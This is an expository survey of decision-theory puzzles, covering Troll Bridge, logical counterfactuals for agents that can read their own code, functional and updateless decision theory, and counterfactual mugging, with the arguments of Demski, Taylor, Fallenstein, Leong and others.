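Demski avoids computing counterfactual expectations from conditional ones because of a decision problem called Troll Bridge. An agent can cross a bridge, which is worth +10 if it gets across safely, or stay put, which is worth 0. A troll under the bridge knows exactly how the agent reasons. If the agent crosses for a bad reason, the troll blows up the bridge, which is worth −10 to the agent. Otherwise the troll does nothing.

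Sam Eisenstat first devised the problem without a troll. In *A Counterexample to an Informal Conjecture on Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals*, one action gives a reward of 10 if Peano arithmetic is consistent and 0 if it isn't, while the other always gives 5. An agent that acts only on proofs has an excuse for taking the 5, because Peano arithmetic can't prove its own consistency unless it is inconsistent. But the agent can prove "if I take the first action, I get 0", and Eisenstat argues that this isn't what would happen. Demski's *Troll Bridge* adds a version for agents that weigh probabilities, in which the agent seems clearly mistaken.

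### The proof

This agent gives probability 1 to whatever it can prove and probability 0 to whatever it can refute. It has three rules:

- If its probability of crossing is 0, it crosses.
- If its probability of staying is 0, it stays.
- Otherwise, it takes the action with the higher conditional expectation, and stays if there is a tie.

The first two rules are a form of playing chicken, the remedy for spurious counterfactuals in the five-and-ten problem. Crossing for "a bad reason" means crossing under the first rule. If the agent gives probability 0 only to what it can refute, it crosses under that rule only when its logic has proved something false.

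Let T be the statement "if the agent crosses, it gets −10". The agent can reason as follows:

1. Suppose T has a proof.
2. Suppose also that the agent crosses. It must do so under the first rule or the third.
3. It can't be the third. The agent is certain of T, so its conditional expectation for crossing is −10, and staying is worth 0.
4. So the agent crosses under the first rule, which is a bad reason. The troll blows up the bridge and the agent gets −10.
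5. So, if T has a proof and the agent crosses, it gets −10. In other words, if T has a proof, T is true.
6. By Löb's theorem, T has a proof.

Only the last step uses Löb's theorem. The earlier steps follow from the agent's rules and the troll's. Having proved T, the agent is certain that crossing would be a disaster, so it doesn't cross.

The agent isn't weighing a risk. If it thought there was a probability q that it would be crossing for a bad reason, crossing would be worth

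10(1 − q) − 10q = 10 − 20q,

and it should cross whenever q is below one half. Demski points out that the agent would stay even if the explosion cost it only 0.000001. An agent that weighed the odds would then stay only if it were more than 99.99999% sure of an explosion. This agent is completely sure, but only because of the proof.

Experience doesn't help much either. Demski describes a version in which the agent uses a logical inductor (the betting market from earlier sections) and sometimes explores at random, and the troll punishes exploration. The agent may cross deliberately for a long time, getting +10 each time, until it finds the proof and stops.

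*Achilles Heels for AGI/ASI via Decision Theoretic Adversaries* (2020) presents this as a dilemma. An agent that goes along with any proof about what it will do is vulnerable to spurious proofs, while one prepared to defy such proofs is vulnerable to the troll. Demski doesn't think we can just drop the chicken rule, since spurious proofs are much more common than trolls.

### Is the troll just unfair?

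A troll can also defeat an agent that uses no logic. Suppose an agent learns only from rewards and sometimes crosses at random, and the troll blows up the bridge only on those random crossings. If the agent starts with a low estimate of crossing's value, it will cross only at random, and each explosion will confirm the estimate. An agent that starts with a high estimate crosses deliberately, gets +10 and keeps crossing. This failure depends on the agent's initial estimate, whereas in Troll Bridge the agent refuses to cross whatever its initial beliefs.

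We could make this troll harsher by having it also punish anyone who crosses without a record of safe crossings. Then nobody could build up a record, and every agent would learn not to cross. Their reasoning would be sound, like that of someone who keeps their hand out of a fire. The original Troll Bridge is disturbing because it seems the agent could just cross safely.

*Musings on Exploration* denies that the problem is a good argument against EDT with exploration, because a similar problem plausibly arises for almost any agent. A commenter on *Troll Bridge* argues for a similar claim. If the troll punishes any agent that crosses when crossing provably turns out badly, the same proof seems to work for any method of evaluating counterfactuals, as long as the agent expects more than −10 from staying.

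Demski replies that this troll punishes people whose counterfactuals differ from what they can prove, which assumes the answer to the question. A fair troll has to use a definition of "a bad reason" that defenders of the theory being tested would accept. Crossing because you were certain you wouldn't cross seems to be a bad reason. But some defenders of proof-based decision theory have told Demski that it makes sense for the agent to think it controls whether arithmetic is consistent, in which case its reasoning isn't bad and the problem is unfair.

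### Supposing an action and learning of it

Troll Bridge mainly challenges what Demski calls the inferential theory of counterfactuals. On this theory, counterfactual reasoning is just hypothetical reasoning. To find out what would happen if you took an action, you add the assumption that you take it to what you know and see what follows. A Bayesian conditions on the action, and a proof-based agent adds it as an axiom. Either way, once you have proved "if I cross, I get −10", supposing that you cross leads you to conclude that you get −10.

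This is the right way for an onlooker to reason. Someone who knows the agent's code and sees it step onto the bridge should conclude that its logic is faulty and expect an explosion. Another commenter on *Troll Bridge* makes this point and adds that the agent, while deciding, should consider only what crossing would cause, not what it would reveal about the agent's logic. Demski agrees. So a conditional that helps an onlooker predict the outcome can still lead the agent to decide badly.

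Demski compares the problem to the "smoking lesion", a standard objection to EDT in which smoking is harmless, but a lesion causes both cancer and a tendency to smoke. EDT seems to advise against smoking because it would be a sign of the lesion. In Troll Bridge, the hidden defect is in the agent's logic, and crossing would be a sign of it.

It isn't obvious that the agent is irrational. One commenter paraphrases the agent's reasoning in the purely logical version roughly like this: if I cross, I must have proved that crossing is a good idea, so I have proved that I'm consistent, so I'm inconsistent, so the bridge blows up. Demski concedes that this reasoning may be sensible for an agent that needs a proof before it acts, but not for one that can take a calculated risk.

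Demski illustrates the mistake with a chess player who could force checkmate in four moves by endangering their queen. The player reasons that only poor players endanger their queen, and that a poor player would bungle the next few moves, so the sacrifice would fail. Playing cautiously after several bad moves is reasonable. But here the sacrifice looks bad only because the player expects to play badly after it, and they expect that only because the sacrifice looks bad.

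### Agreement in fact but not under a hypothesis

A separate counterfactual expectation blocks the proof at step 3. Suppose the agent chooses by its counterfactual expectations, which are +10 for crossing and 0 for staying, and a proof of T doesn't force it to change them. If T had a proof, the agent's conditional expectation for crossing would be −10, but it would cross anyway because its counterfactual expectation would still be +10. That is a good reason to cross, so the troll would do nothing and the agent would get +10. T would then be false despite having a proof. Step 5 therefore fails, and Löb's theorem can't be applied.

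Without a proof of T, the conditional expectation for crossing can also be +10. The two expectations are then equal, so the bookmaker of the previous section has no difference to exploit. In *My Current Take on Counterfactuals*, Demski proposes that counterfactual and conditional expectations should agree in fact but need not agree inside a hypothesis. In this example, they differ only under the hypothesis that T has a proof, and T has no proof.

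This limits how strong a consistency condition can be. If the agent had to keep the two expectations equal under every supposition, its counterfactual expectation at step 3 would also be −10, and the proof would go through again. Even the matching condition causes some trouble here. Let p be the agent's probability of crossing, and x what it thinks crossing would have brought in the cases where it stays. If it is certain of T, the averaging formula gives a counterfactual expectation of

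−10p + (1 − p)x.

Since x can't be more than 10, this is positive only if p is below one half. So an agent that obeys the matching condition under this supposition can prefer crossing only while it thinks it probably won't cross. This is odd but perhaps tolerable, because on this supposition its logic has proved a falsehood.

Demski thinks the dilemma would disappear if the troll blew up the bridge whenever the two expectations differed, because the troll would then be punishing everyone who departs from EDT. Followers of EDT don't cross, so it would be obvious that nobody should cross.

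### Attempts at a construction

In the example, the two expectations happen to be equal. The proposal needs a way to make them equal without making the agent's counterfactuals follow every proof, and Demski had no general construction for this in 2021.

An earlier attempt, *Passing Troll Bridge*, instead loosens the link between proofs and beliefs. In its version of the problem, a safe crossing is worth 1, staying is worth 0.5 and an explosion is worth 0, and the troll punishes exploration. In an ordinary logical inductor, a trader who bets on a proved statement risks nothing and can bet as much as it likes, so a proof of T would quickly make the agent believe T. The paper's modified inductor caps every trade, even a riskless one. It also adds an "enforcer", a trader that starts buying shares in a successful crossing when their price falls below 51 cents and spends its whole budget by the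 time the price reaches 50.5 cents. While the enforcer has money left, crossing looks better than staying.

If the enforcer starts with enough money, the agent will very probably keep crossing forever, except when it explores. This assumes that proofs about past rounds don't arrive in an order that favours explosions, and that a gambler with bad odds is very unlikely to ever catch up with a much richer opponent. The essay's author is extremely confident of the second assumption but hasn't proved it. The modified market also no longer counts as a logical inductor, though the author finds that it keeps all the good properties proved for logical inductors. The author calls the solution "horribly hacky" and expects the true solution not to need exploration.

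Demski objects that the looseness has no principled basis. Traders can make a riskless profit by closing the gap between prices and proofs, so the usual standards for good beliefs favour closing it. But closing it makes the agent's decisions worse.

Demski's own suggestions leave most beliefs tied to proofs and change only the expectations that guide action. One suggestion is the more restrictive theory from the previous section, under which experience would bring the two expectations together. If the two kept differing about crossing, a patient agent that wasn't afraid of disaster would have a reason to test them and would keep crossing until they matched. This argument is so far only an outline.

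The other suggestion is a new kind of refundable bet. In the two-ticket version from the previous section, a proof of T immediately makes the ticket on a safe crossing worthless, even if every crossing so far has gone well, and the price of the whole bet falls to zero. Demski proposes selling the two tickets as an inseparable pair, though he admits this "sounds like a huge hack". The pair pays out only once the agent has crossed or stayed, so traders who trust the proof could profit from it only if the agent crossed and the bridge really blew up. If that never happens, the price can stay at the level based on past crossings.

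A reader of Demski's essay reports having a theory of logical counterfactuals under which the agent crosses the bridge and its counterfactual expectations stay consistent with its conditional ones. The reader says the theory isn't fully formalised and doesn't explain how an agent would learn.

Another commenter doubts that separating the two kinds of expectation is enough. The agent's counterfactuals must come from some system of reasoning, X. If X is at all like ordinary logic, a troll can blow up the bridge whenever X is inconsistent, and the agent can repeat the whole proof inside X. X avoids this only if it lacks some rule of inference that the proof uses. But if we knew which rule to give up, we could give it up everywhere and wouldn't need two kinds of expectation.

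*Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) takes something like this second course. It shows that standard logics of knowledge and belief become inconsistent once they can express self-referential sentences, because Löb's theorem follows from their rules. It then presents two logics that avoid the problem. An agent using one of them couldn't take step 6 by Löb's theorem, but it would still need some reason to expect a safe crossing.

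Demski accepts that the objection about X is serious but answers that X could be extremely weak, since a subjectivist puts very few constraints on counterfactuals. But a weak X permits bad counterfactuals as well as good ones. An agent that starts out believing that crossing would bring −10, and so never tries it, may be just as coherent as one that crosses. Demski concedes that the proposal only makes crossing permissible. It gives no way to show that the agent who stays is irrational.

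## A robot that reads its own source code

To show that the agent made a mistake by staying off the bridge, we have to say what would have happened if it had crossed. But the agent is a program, and a program that outputs "stay" on a given input does so as a matter of logic. Taylor isolates this difficulty in a story about a robot.

Suppose you learn some physics and discover that you are a robot running a program called A. You believe that you can take either action X or action Y, and you take X. Later you run A on a computer, give it everything you had observed before choosing, and find that it outputs X. You still want to say that you could have taken Y. If so, there should be a possible world where you have the same code and observations but A outputs Y. A's output on a given input is as fixed as the sum of two numbers, so this world contains a contradiction. A counterfactual about such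 a world is called a logical counterfactual.

The difficulty is worse here than in the bets on determinism. In those bets, the laws and the past entailed what you did, but we can imagine different laws or a different past without contradiction. The robot is asking about a different output from A on the same input, which we can't imagine without contradiction. Running A on a different input would show what it does in a new situation, but it wouldn't answer the robot's question.

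The problem also arises before the robot chooses. To compare X and Y, it needs to know what would happen if it took Y. But if it is going to take X, every world where A outputs Y is contradictory, even if the robot hasn't worked this out yet.

Three claims conflict: that there is a fact about what would have happened if you had taken Y, that your code would still have been A, and that A would still have output X. Theorists disagree about which to give up.

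### Supposing that the program had a different output

Functional decision theory (FDT) keeps the code and changes its output. It comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley, where Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), in *Functional Decision Theory*, proposed that an agent should treat its decision as the output of a fixed mathematical function and ask which output would bring the best results. If f is the function that the agent's code computes on its present input, FDT replaces CDT's counterfactual expectation with

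F(a) = Σ P((f outputs a) > s) · u(a, s), summed over all states s.

This makes a difference when other things depend on f. Two working calculators on opposite sides of the universe both show 7336 for 6288 + 1048, although neither affects the other. Yudkowsky and Soares say that two systems "subjunctively depend" on a function if both compute it. A coincidence doesn't count. A calculator in Paris and one in Tokyo may both happen to be pink, but the one in Tokyo would still be pink if someone had bought a green one in Paris instead.

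In Newcomb's problem, the predictor has an accurate model of the agent, so the forecast depends on f. FDT therefore recommends taking one box, as EDT does. In the smoking lesion problem, the lesion doesn't compute f, so the chance of cancer is the same whatever f outputs, and FDT recommends smoking, as CDT does. In *Cheating Death in Damascus*, Levinstein and Soares present this combination as an advantage over both older theories.

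We could instead suppose, perhaps more simply, that the robot's body does Y while A still outputs X, as if something had interfered with the wiring. Yudkowsky and Soares think that CDT asks agents to imagine something like this. Schwarz disagrees in *On Functional Decision Theory*. On his account, when causal decision theorists ask what would happen if you took one box, they imagine that you decided to take one box, and so that your decision function had that output, but not that the predictor's forecast was different.

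To calculate F(a), Yudkowsky and Soares adapt the procedure for causal models. The agent's model contains a variable for f's output, with arrows from it to the agent's act and the predictor's forecast. The agent sets this variable to each possible value in turn and follows the arrows. The calculation itself produces no contradiction, because setting the variable disconnects it from the arithmetic that determines its real value.

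Knowing where to draw the arrows is the hard part. Researchers can discover causal arrows by experiment, but nobody can run an experiment in which a function has a different output. Yudkowsky and Soares call this perhaps the largest open problem for their theory. They describe the agent's imagined scenarios as tools, like notes on scratch paper, not possible worlds that exist independently of anyone's mind. Although this sounds like the subjective view, FDT gives good advice only if the arrows are accurate, and the theory doesn't explain what makes them accurate.

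They take some comfort from mathematicians, who reason easily about what would follow from an unproved conjecture, even though a false conjecture contradicts the axioms. This comparison should help a robot that hasn't yet worked out what it will do, but it is less help to one that has already run A and knows the output.

Several people have tried to fill the gap. Soares and Fallenstein, in *Two Attempts to Formalize Counterpossible Reasoning in Deterministic Settings*, discuss one approach based on graphs and another on searching for proofs. Scott Garrabrant conjectured that proof lengths might identify the genuine consequences of a false statement. Eisenstat's example about the consistency of arithmetic, from the previous section, was a reply to this conjecture. *A Counterexample to an Informal Conjecture on Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals* argues that we should trust our intuition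 about the example over the conjecture.

Schwarz objects that nobody has a good model of how to suppose something impossible. In a proof by contradiction, mathematicians accept whatever follows from the false assumption. An agent that did this would conclude that if f had output "take both boxes", the opaque box would have been empty, but also that it would have held a million dollars and a round square. Its credences would also become incoherent, because it would presumably stay certain of basic arithmetic, which entails that f doesn't have this output, while being certain that f does.

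It is also unclear how much else changes under the supposition. In one of Schwarz's examples, having children would make your life miserable, but your father probably faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT recommended not having children, you might well not exist. You would rather exist miserably than not at all, so FDT tells you to have children. Followers of FDT therefore end up with much worse lives than followers of CDT.

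Schwarz wonders why the agent shouldn't suppose "I am the kind of agent who chooses Y here", which involves no contradiction. Kocurek develops a similar idea in *Counterpossibles, Functional Decision Theory, and Artificial Agents*. "My decision algorithm" can mean whichever algorithm I would have had, and in that sense my algorithm could easily have had a different output. FDT needs the impossible supposition only if I am certain that I would have had this very algorithm whatever it recommended. The problem seldom arises for people, since few of them know their own algorithm, but it may arise for a machine that can read its code.

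Even then, Kocurek thinks the problem is solvable. Someone who says "if Pluto were a planet, there would be nine planets" is imagining a different use of the word "planet", not a different solar system. Supposing the impossible might similarly involve reinterpreting words. The agent's credences can then stay coherent, as long as we distinguish the agent's use of words like "not" from our own. This answers one of Schwarz's worries, but it doesn't determine which reinterpretations are reasonable. Kocurek says this depends on context, and that artificial agents might learn by trial which ones work best for them.

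### Do two machines compute the same thing?

In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* (2019), the philosopher William MacAskill questions an earlier step, the assumption that there is a fact about which algorithm a system runs. He imagines a foreign calculator that is just like ours, except that it shows a minus sign exactly when ours doesn't. It computes the negative of each sum if the sign means what it means here, but the same sums as ours if people there use the sign to mark positive numbers. MacAskill argues that there is no further fact about which function it computes. In the same way, there may be no fact about whether the predictor ran your algorithm, and therefore no fact about what FDT recommends.

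The calculator example doesn't seem decisive, because on either interpretation the foreign display would have been different if the sum had been different. A more serious problem is that most accounts of computation let us interpret the same physical process as computing many different functions. If part of the American economy happened to match f on some interpretation, then supposing that f had a different output would mean supposing that the economy was different too, and an agent following FDT would have to take this into account.

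Demski accepts that this is a big challenge, but is willing to assume there are facts about which computations a physical process runs. Whether an organism is suffering seems to depend on such facts, so we may need them anyway. Demski adds that Bayesians already regard the probabilities that describe a problem as indeterminate, and that we could treat logical counterfactuals as subjective in the same way, though less indeterminacy is still better.

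An example in Leong's *Deconfusing Logical Counterfactuals* (2019) supports the subjective reading. Two people each choose one of two options, here called red and blue. A predictor knows that each will choose red if told either that the other will choose red or that the other will make the same choice as they do. The predictor tells the first person that the second will choose red, and tells the second that the first will make the same choice as they do. Both have been told the truth, but the first regards the second's choice as settled, while the second thinks the first's choice varies with their own. So whether one choice depends on another seems to be partly a matter of what each person knows.

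MacAskill also points out that many predictors don't model the agent at all. If Scots tend to take one box and the English tend to take both, a predictor can use nationality to predict the choice, and FDT then apparently recommends taking both boxes. This is close to Neal's distinction between predictors who sort people into groups and predictors who simulate them. MacAskill finds the distinction arbitrary, because we could turn one kind of predictor into the other by tiny steps, and at some step the advice would suddenly change. Demski replies that under any theory that compares expected values, a tiny change can alter which of two actions the theory recommends.

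### No fact about what would have happened

Taylor rejects logical counterfactuals and considers two alternatives. One, which Taylor calls counterfactual nonrealism, is that there is no fact about what would have happened if you had taken Y. On this view, there are only the actions you take and the observations you get. The options you consider beforehand reflect only your uncertainty about which action you will take.

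Taylor's subjective implication decision theory, which recommended one box in Newcomb's problem, fits this view. Its conditionals use the "if" of formal logic, so they stop being useful once you have run A and know that it outputs X, because every conditional about taking Y is then true.

The main drawback Taylor finds is that one agent can hardly judge another's choice. Suppose a robot takes a $5 bill and leaves a $10 bill, and an engineer who had read its code knew it would. From her standpoint, "if the robot takes the ten, it gets nothing" is as true as "if the robot takes the ten, it gets $10", so these conditionals give her no reason to call the choice a mistake. The robot had more informative conditionals before it chose, but they reflected an uncertainty that she doesn't share.

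A commenter replied that this relativism isn't serious, because whoever knows more is more right. That is a good answer if the question is what the robot will do, but it doesn't help the engineer criticise the robot, since her extra knowledge is what makes her conditionals useless.

Demski thinks a nonrealist should use conditional probabilities instead. If we treat these as basic rather than as ratios of unconditional probabilities, as one remedy for the five-and-ten problem does, the engineer can be certain that the robot takes the five and still expect it to get $10 given that it takes the ten. She can then say that the robot chose badly, judged by her own expectations. But the robot may have had different conditional expectations. If there is no fact about what it would have got by taking the ten, she needs a consistency condition linking her beliefs to the robot's before she can call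 its expectations wrong.

Demski also doubts that a nonrealist can describe an agent as a function from observations to actions. If the robot saw a red light, its code still determines what it would have done on seeing a green one, and this seems to be a fact about something that never happened. Taylor replies that it is an ordinary logical fact about A, which doesn't require supposing that A outputs something it doesn't. So someone can accept facts about how the robot would have responded to other observations while denying that there are facts about what its untaken actions would have led to.

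### A different program

Taylor came to prefer the view that if you had taken Y, your code would not have been A. A program determines only one policy. A robot that takes Y where you took X has a different policy, so it must have different code, say B. Taylor concludes that your original question contains a mistake. You asked what would have happened if you had taken Y after reading that your code was A. But if you had been a robot that takes Y in that situation, your code would not have been A, and you would not have read that it was.

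This removes the contradiction, since a robot could run B. It also blocks spurious counterfactuals, because a proof that A outputs X doesn't show what happens if your code is something else. But you have to accept that what you read about yourself in the morning can depend on what you would do in the afternoon. And if your code was B, your programmers wrote B, so something that led them to write it must have been different too. Taylor expects this difference to trace back to different chance events, initial conditions or laws, or to your being a different robot. In Dorr's counterfactuals about raising a hand, the distant past is different in much the same way.

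Yudkowsky and Soares had considered and rejected a similar idea, in which the agent asks what would happen if it used a different decision function. They objected that the predictor in Newcomb's problem has predicted the function the agent really uses, so the agent would still have to imagine that function having a different output. This is a good objection if the counterfactual changes only the agent. On Taylor's view, however, the robot would have had B from the start, so a predictor who examined its code would have examined B.

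Many programs output Y in your situation, and Taylor agrees that nothing singles out one of them as the program you would have had. Often this doesn't matter, because they all lead to the same result. A commenter suggests using A′, a program exactly like A except that it outputs Y in this one situation. Taylor accepts this as one version of the view, but warns that some ways of adding exceptions to a program are "stupid", and that a troll could punish programs changed in those ways.

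Demski doubts that a robot will make good decisions by imagining worlds in which its code is different. Suppose a robot repeatedly chooses between left, which always pays $10, and right, which always pays $5. Its code makes it go left. To evaluate going right, it has to imagine having code that goes right despite everything it has learned. The most probable world in which somebody wrote such code may be very different from ours, and perhaps going right usually pays $100 there. If so, the robot would go right and get $5.

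The robot might never stop making this mistake. Demski imagines a series of alternative selves, each with an exception written into its code. The tenth self usually goes left, but after at least ten turns, it goes right whenever right turns make up at most a tenth of its turns so far. Suppose the worlds that produce these selves vary widely, and one in ten is far better than anything the real robot can achieve. Then a self somewhere around the tenth in the series probably comes from a very good world.

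Once the real robot has gone left 90% of the time, its history looks just like the imagined lucky self's history at the moment when the exception applies. It can be the lucky self only if it now goes right, so it goes right until it has gone left less than 90% of the time, and then the cycle starts again. It averages about $9.50 a turn when it could have $10, because it keeps copying the lucky self. Demski writes that any other behaviour "would prove the real agent unlucky", but admits that the argument is loose, since Taylor hasn't specified a full decision procedure.

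Taylor replies that any account requires imagining something strange. If a robot designed to maximise some quantity goes right, either going right maximises that quantity, the robot is maximising something else, or it isn't a maximiser. Logical counterfactuals require the robot to suppose that going right is the best way to maximise the quantity, when left is obviously better. Taylor finds this much harder to imagine than a robot with different goals. The more exceptions a robot makes, the more evidence it has that it came from a process that produces complicated goals. Taylor compares this to the smoking lesion problem and expects the theory to have a lot in common with EDT.

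Demski found the idea more plausible after this exchange, but still expected it to fail on the same problem. That expectation seems right, because the objection is more about whether the imagined world gives the correct value for going right than about how strange that world is. A supposition that changes only the program's output may be contradictory, but it can leave the payoffs unchanged, so that going right is worth $5. Taylor's supposition is consistent but may change the payoffs. Using A′ would probably keep them the same, but choosing A′ because it changes as little as possible requires saying which changes count as small, which was already the main difficulty with closest possible worlds.

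### Judging someone else's choice

An onlooker who knows everything about a robot and its surroundings can see only one action consistent with what she knows. To ask what the robot should have done, she has to forget something, or pretend to. *Deconfusing Logical Counterfactuals* proposes that logical counterfactuals are about choosing which information to erase. In the five-and-ten problem, the onlooker can forget everything about the agent except that it takes the five with some unknown probability p and the ten otherwise. A lower p is then obviously better.

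She can't always forget this much about the agent. Suppose the agent's first choice leads to a second choice, either between $1,000 and $2,000 or between $0 and $10 million. If she forgets that the agent wants money, she can't say what it would get, whichever it chose first. Leong's solution is to compare policies that cover all the choices at once.

Benya Fallenstein defines the onlooker's counterfactuals more exactly in *Third-person counterfactuals*. You consider first-person counterfactuals when deciding what to do yourself, and third-person counterfactuals when deciding whether another agent should have acted differently. Given a good account of either kind, you can try to construct the other, for example by designing an agent that takes whichever action an onlooker would rate best.

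The onlooker can ask whether a different agent would have done better in the same position, which Fallenstein calls a physical counterfactual, or whether the same agent would have done better by acting differently, which is a logical one. The answers can differ. For any agent, we can construct an "evil" problem that punishes every agent that acts as it does and rewards all others. Some very simple agent will get the reward, so the original agent does badly by the physical standard. But it made no mistake by the logical standard, because it can't act differently from itself and so would have been punished whatever it did.

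Fallenstein's definition of the logical kind uses a formal system for reasoning about what Peano arithmetic can prove. An action leads to an outcome if:

- the system proves "if the agent takes this action, this outcome occurs", and
- the system does not prove that the agent doesn't take this action.

The requirement about what the system does not prove is there to keep out spurious counterfactuals.

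The definition can fail to give an answer in two ways. If the system proves that the agent doesn't take the action, there are "not enough counterfactuals". If it proves neither this nor any particular outcome of the action, the counterfactuals are "ambiguous". For example, suppose one action wins if Peano arithmetic is consistent and the other wins if it isn't. Peano arithmetic can't prove its own consistency, so an onlooker who relies on it can't say what either action leads to. A commenter suggests letting the proofs use an additional true premise, which would settle some of the ambiguous cases.

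Sometimes it is right to give no answer. Suppose the onlooker has one formula for an agent that always takes the third of three actions and another for the agent's surroundings, but nothing marks which parts of the second formula represent the agent's action. Then she can't say what a different action would have changed. Similarly, if you see only a column of donations and their total, without the donors' names, you can't say what the total would have been if a particular donor had given nothing.

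However, the definition gives no answer about Taylor's robot either. Peano arithmetic can prove what any program that eventually stops will output by following it step by step. It therefore proves that A doesn't output Y, so there are too few counterfactuals to say what Y would have led to. The definition is useful mainly for idealised agents whose choices depend on whether a proof of any length exists.

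Fallenstein proves an optimality result for one such agent. The agent goes through the possible outcomes from best to worst, and for each one it looks for an action that provably brings that outcome about. It takes the first such action it finds, or a default action if it finds none.

Suppose that every action leads to some outcome in the sense just defined. The agent won't find a proof that some action achieves more than the best of these outcomes, because that action would then lead to something better than the best. It will stop searching by the time its search reaches the best outcome. So it takes an action that leads to it, and the onlooker can't name a better one. The result also holds whenever some action provably brings about the best outcome of all, even if the other actions lead to no definite outcome.

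*Third-person counterfactuals* calls this result "rather trivial". The onlooker uses the same proof system as the agent, so she approves of its choice for the same reasons it had for making it. This shared standard partly answers Taylor's worry about nonrealism, but their agreement doesn't show that the standard is right.

Fallenstein admits this and gives a case in which it is wrong. One action always pays $5. The other pays $10, unless it is provable that the agent doesn't take it, in which case it pays nothing. Since Peano arithmetic proves only truths, any agent that really takes the second action gets $10, including one that takes it without thinking. But the proof-seeking agent takes the $5, because the formal system proves that the second action would pay it nothing. An argument using Löb's theorem shows that the system proves "if this agent takes the second action, then it is provable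 that the agent doesn't take that action", and the payoff rule then gives "if the agent takes the second action, it gets nothing".

The system doesn't prove that the agent won't take the second action, so the definition treats this conditional as a genuine counterfactual. Both actions lead to definite outcomes, and the optimality result applies. The onlooker concludes that the agent did as well as it could, and unlike in the ambiguous cases, she sees no sign of a problem. A stronger proof system would avoid this mistake, but Fallenstein notes that one can construct a similar problem for it. The agent does fail the physical standard, since a simpler agent in the same position would have got $10, but so does every agent that faces its own evil problem.

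## A payment that depends on what one would have done

In Newcomb's problem, the predictor forecasts a choice that you go on to make, so anyone can check the forecast afterwards, but in counterfactual mugging your payoff can depend on a forecast about a choice you never face. Vladimir Nesov introduced the problem in *Counterfactual Mugging* (2009), and Taylor discusses a version in which a perfect predictor tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, the predictor asks you for $10. On tails, the predictor gives you $1,000,000 if you would have paid on heads, and nothing otherwise.

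Suppose you hear about all this only after the coin has landed heads. Before the toss, a policy of paying on heads was worth

0.5 · (−10) + 0.5 · 1,000,000 = $499,995,

and a policy of refusing was worth nothing. Now that the coin has landed heads, paying is worth −$10 and refusing is still worth nothing.

Nesov rules out the easy reasons for paying. You had no chance to bind yourself in advance, you will never meet the predictor again, and there is practically no parallel world where the coin landed the other way. Under CDT, you should refuse, because paying brings you nothing. You should also refuse under EDT, even though it favors taking one box in Newcomb's problem. You already know that the coin landed heads, so paying is no evidence that you will get the million.

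### What the forecast is about

Nesov stipulates that the predictor can "compute the counterfactual truth" about what you would do, which assumes that there is such a truth. You can compare the forecast with what you do if the coin lands heads, but then no money depends on the forecast. On tails, a million dollars depends on it, but the matching condition can't help because nobody asks you for the $10, so there is no action for the forecast to match.

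Demski calls a counterfactual "real" if it can be true or false whether or not its condition is met. Suppose the coin has landed tails. The claim that you pay on heads can be expressed in three ways. In formal logic, "if the coin landed heads, I pay" and "if the coin landed heads, I refuse" are both automatically true. If conditional probability is treated as a ratio, the probability of paying given heads is undefined, because heads now has probability zero. But if you are a program, "this program outputs 'pay' on the input 'heads'" can still be true or false, so it is a real counterfactual. Taylor accepts facts of this kind as ordinary logical facts about a program. Someone who rejects real counterfactuals can say only that the predictor uses some method to work out what you would have done, and that no method is the correct one.

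It is less clear that there is such a fact for people, because whether you would have paid might have depended on chance events in your brain. If so, there may be no more of a fact about it than about how an untossed coin would have landed. But the problem doesn't require a definite fact. If you would have paid with chance r, the predictor can give you the million with probability r. Your policy is then worth $499,995 · r on average, so the more likely you are to pay, the better.

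Taylor raises a different difficulty, which comes from requiring that an agent's observations be able to falsify its beliefs about its actions. The claim that the predictor is accurate on tails connects a payment made on tails with a choice made on heads. These never happen in the same world, so the agent cannot test the claim. Taylor fixes this by having the predictor make its forecast before the toss and keep it secret if the coin lands heads. The agent can then test the claim "if the coin lands heads, the forecast matches my choice".

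The repair also helps an onlooker. Suppose the predictor seals forecasts about 1,000 people and then tosses a coin for each of them. About 500 coins land heads, and the onlooker can compare the forecasts about those people with what they do. The coin is fair and independent of the forecasts, so these people are a random sample. If all their forecasts are right, the onlooker has good reason to trust the others too. Nobody can check the forecast about anyone whose coin landed tails. But a subjectivist can accept the predictor's record as evidence of how likely someone is to pay when asked, given a forecast that they will, without believing in a further fact about what each person who was never asked would have done.

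Even with the repair, an agent following Taylor's own decision theory refuses to pay after seeing heads, because it can infer that paying would leave it $10 poorer. If the agent decides before the toss, it decides to pay, because it infers that the predictor will foresee its decision. So after seeing heads, the agent does something it would earlier have wanted to prevent. Taylor suspects the problem comes from treating an agent as one thing with a single sequence of observations and actions, but hasn't developed an alternative.

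### Choosing a policy before looking

Updateless decision theory (UDT) avoids this inconsistency. The agent chooses the policy with the highest expected value by its prior, the probabilities it had before it observed anything, and then follows that policy. Here the best policy is to pay on heads, so the agent pays. It uses the observation to determine which part of the policy to carry out, but doesn't re-evaluate the policy.

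Demski argues that people who think about decision theory in advance should favour the updateless approach. For a follower of CDT or EDT, it is the way of making future decisions that has the highest expected value by their present estimates. Demski compares the alternative to deciding that you should go to the grocery store even if it turns out to be closed, then learning that it is closed and going home. Learning something can change what you should do, but not what you should do given that information. An agent that expects to disagree with its own plans also has a reason to rewrite itself. In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) look for conditions under which agents keep their properties over time, and sketch basic results for several versions of UDT.

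Leong agrees about future cases, but asks why you should pay if you had never considered the problem before the coin landed. You may wish you had committed to paying, but you didn't. Leong also finds the appeal to the average circular, because the average includes what you would have received on tails, and the disagreement is about whether that should count. Demski replies that the problem as stated includes both results of the toss, and that anyone discussing it now is thinking ahead. This is a good reason to adopt a policy now of paying. It is a weaker reason to pay for someone who first hears of the problem after the coin has landed, which is the case Leong cares about.

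Leong prefers to argue from a symmetric version. Whichever way the coin lands, the predictor asks you for $100, and it gives you $10,000 if you would also have paid had the coin landed the other way. People who always pay gain $9,900 however the coin lands, and people who never pay get nothing. So someone who ignores what they would have done does worse in both cases, and we can see this without averaging over them.

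But the symmetric version doesn't fully support paying in the original. As someone pointed out to Leong, EDT would probably pay in the symmetric version, because paying on heads is evidence that you would have paid on tails. In the original, paying on heads only loses you money, so you can consistently refuse there and pay in the symmetric version.

### Does a predictable agent have a choice?

*Decisions are not about changing the world* argues that physics rules out agents who change the world just by deciding to. On this view, people are automatons who think of themselves as free, and what they call making a choice is learning which possible world they live in.

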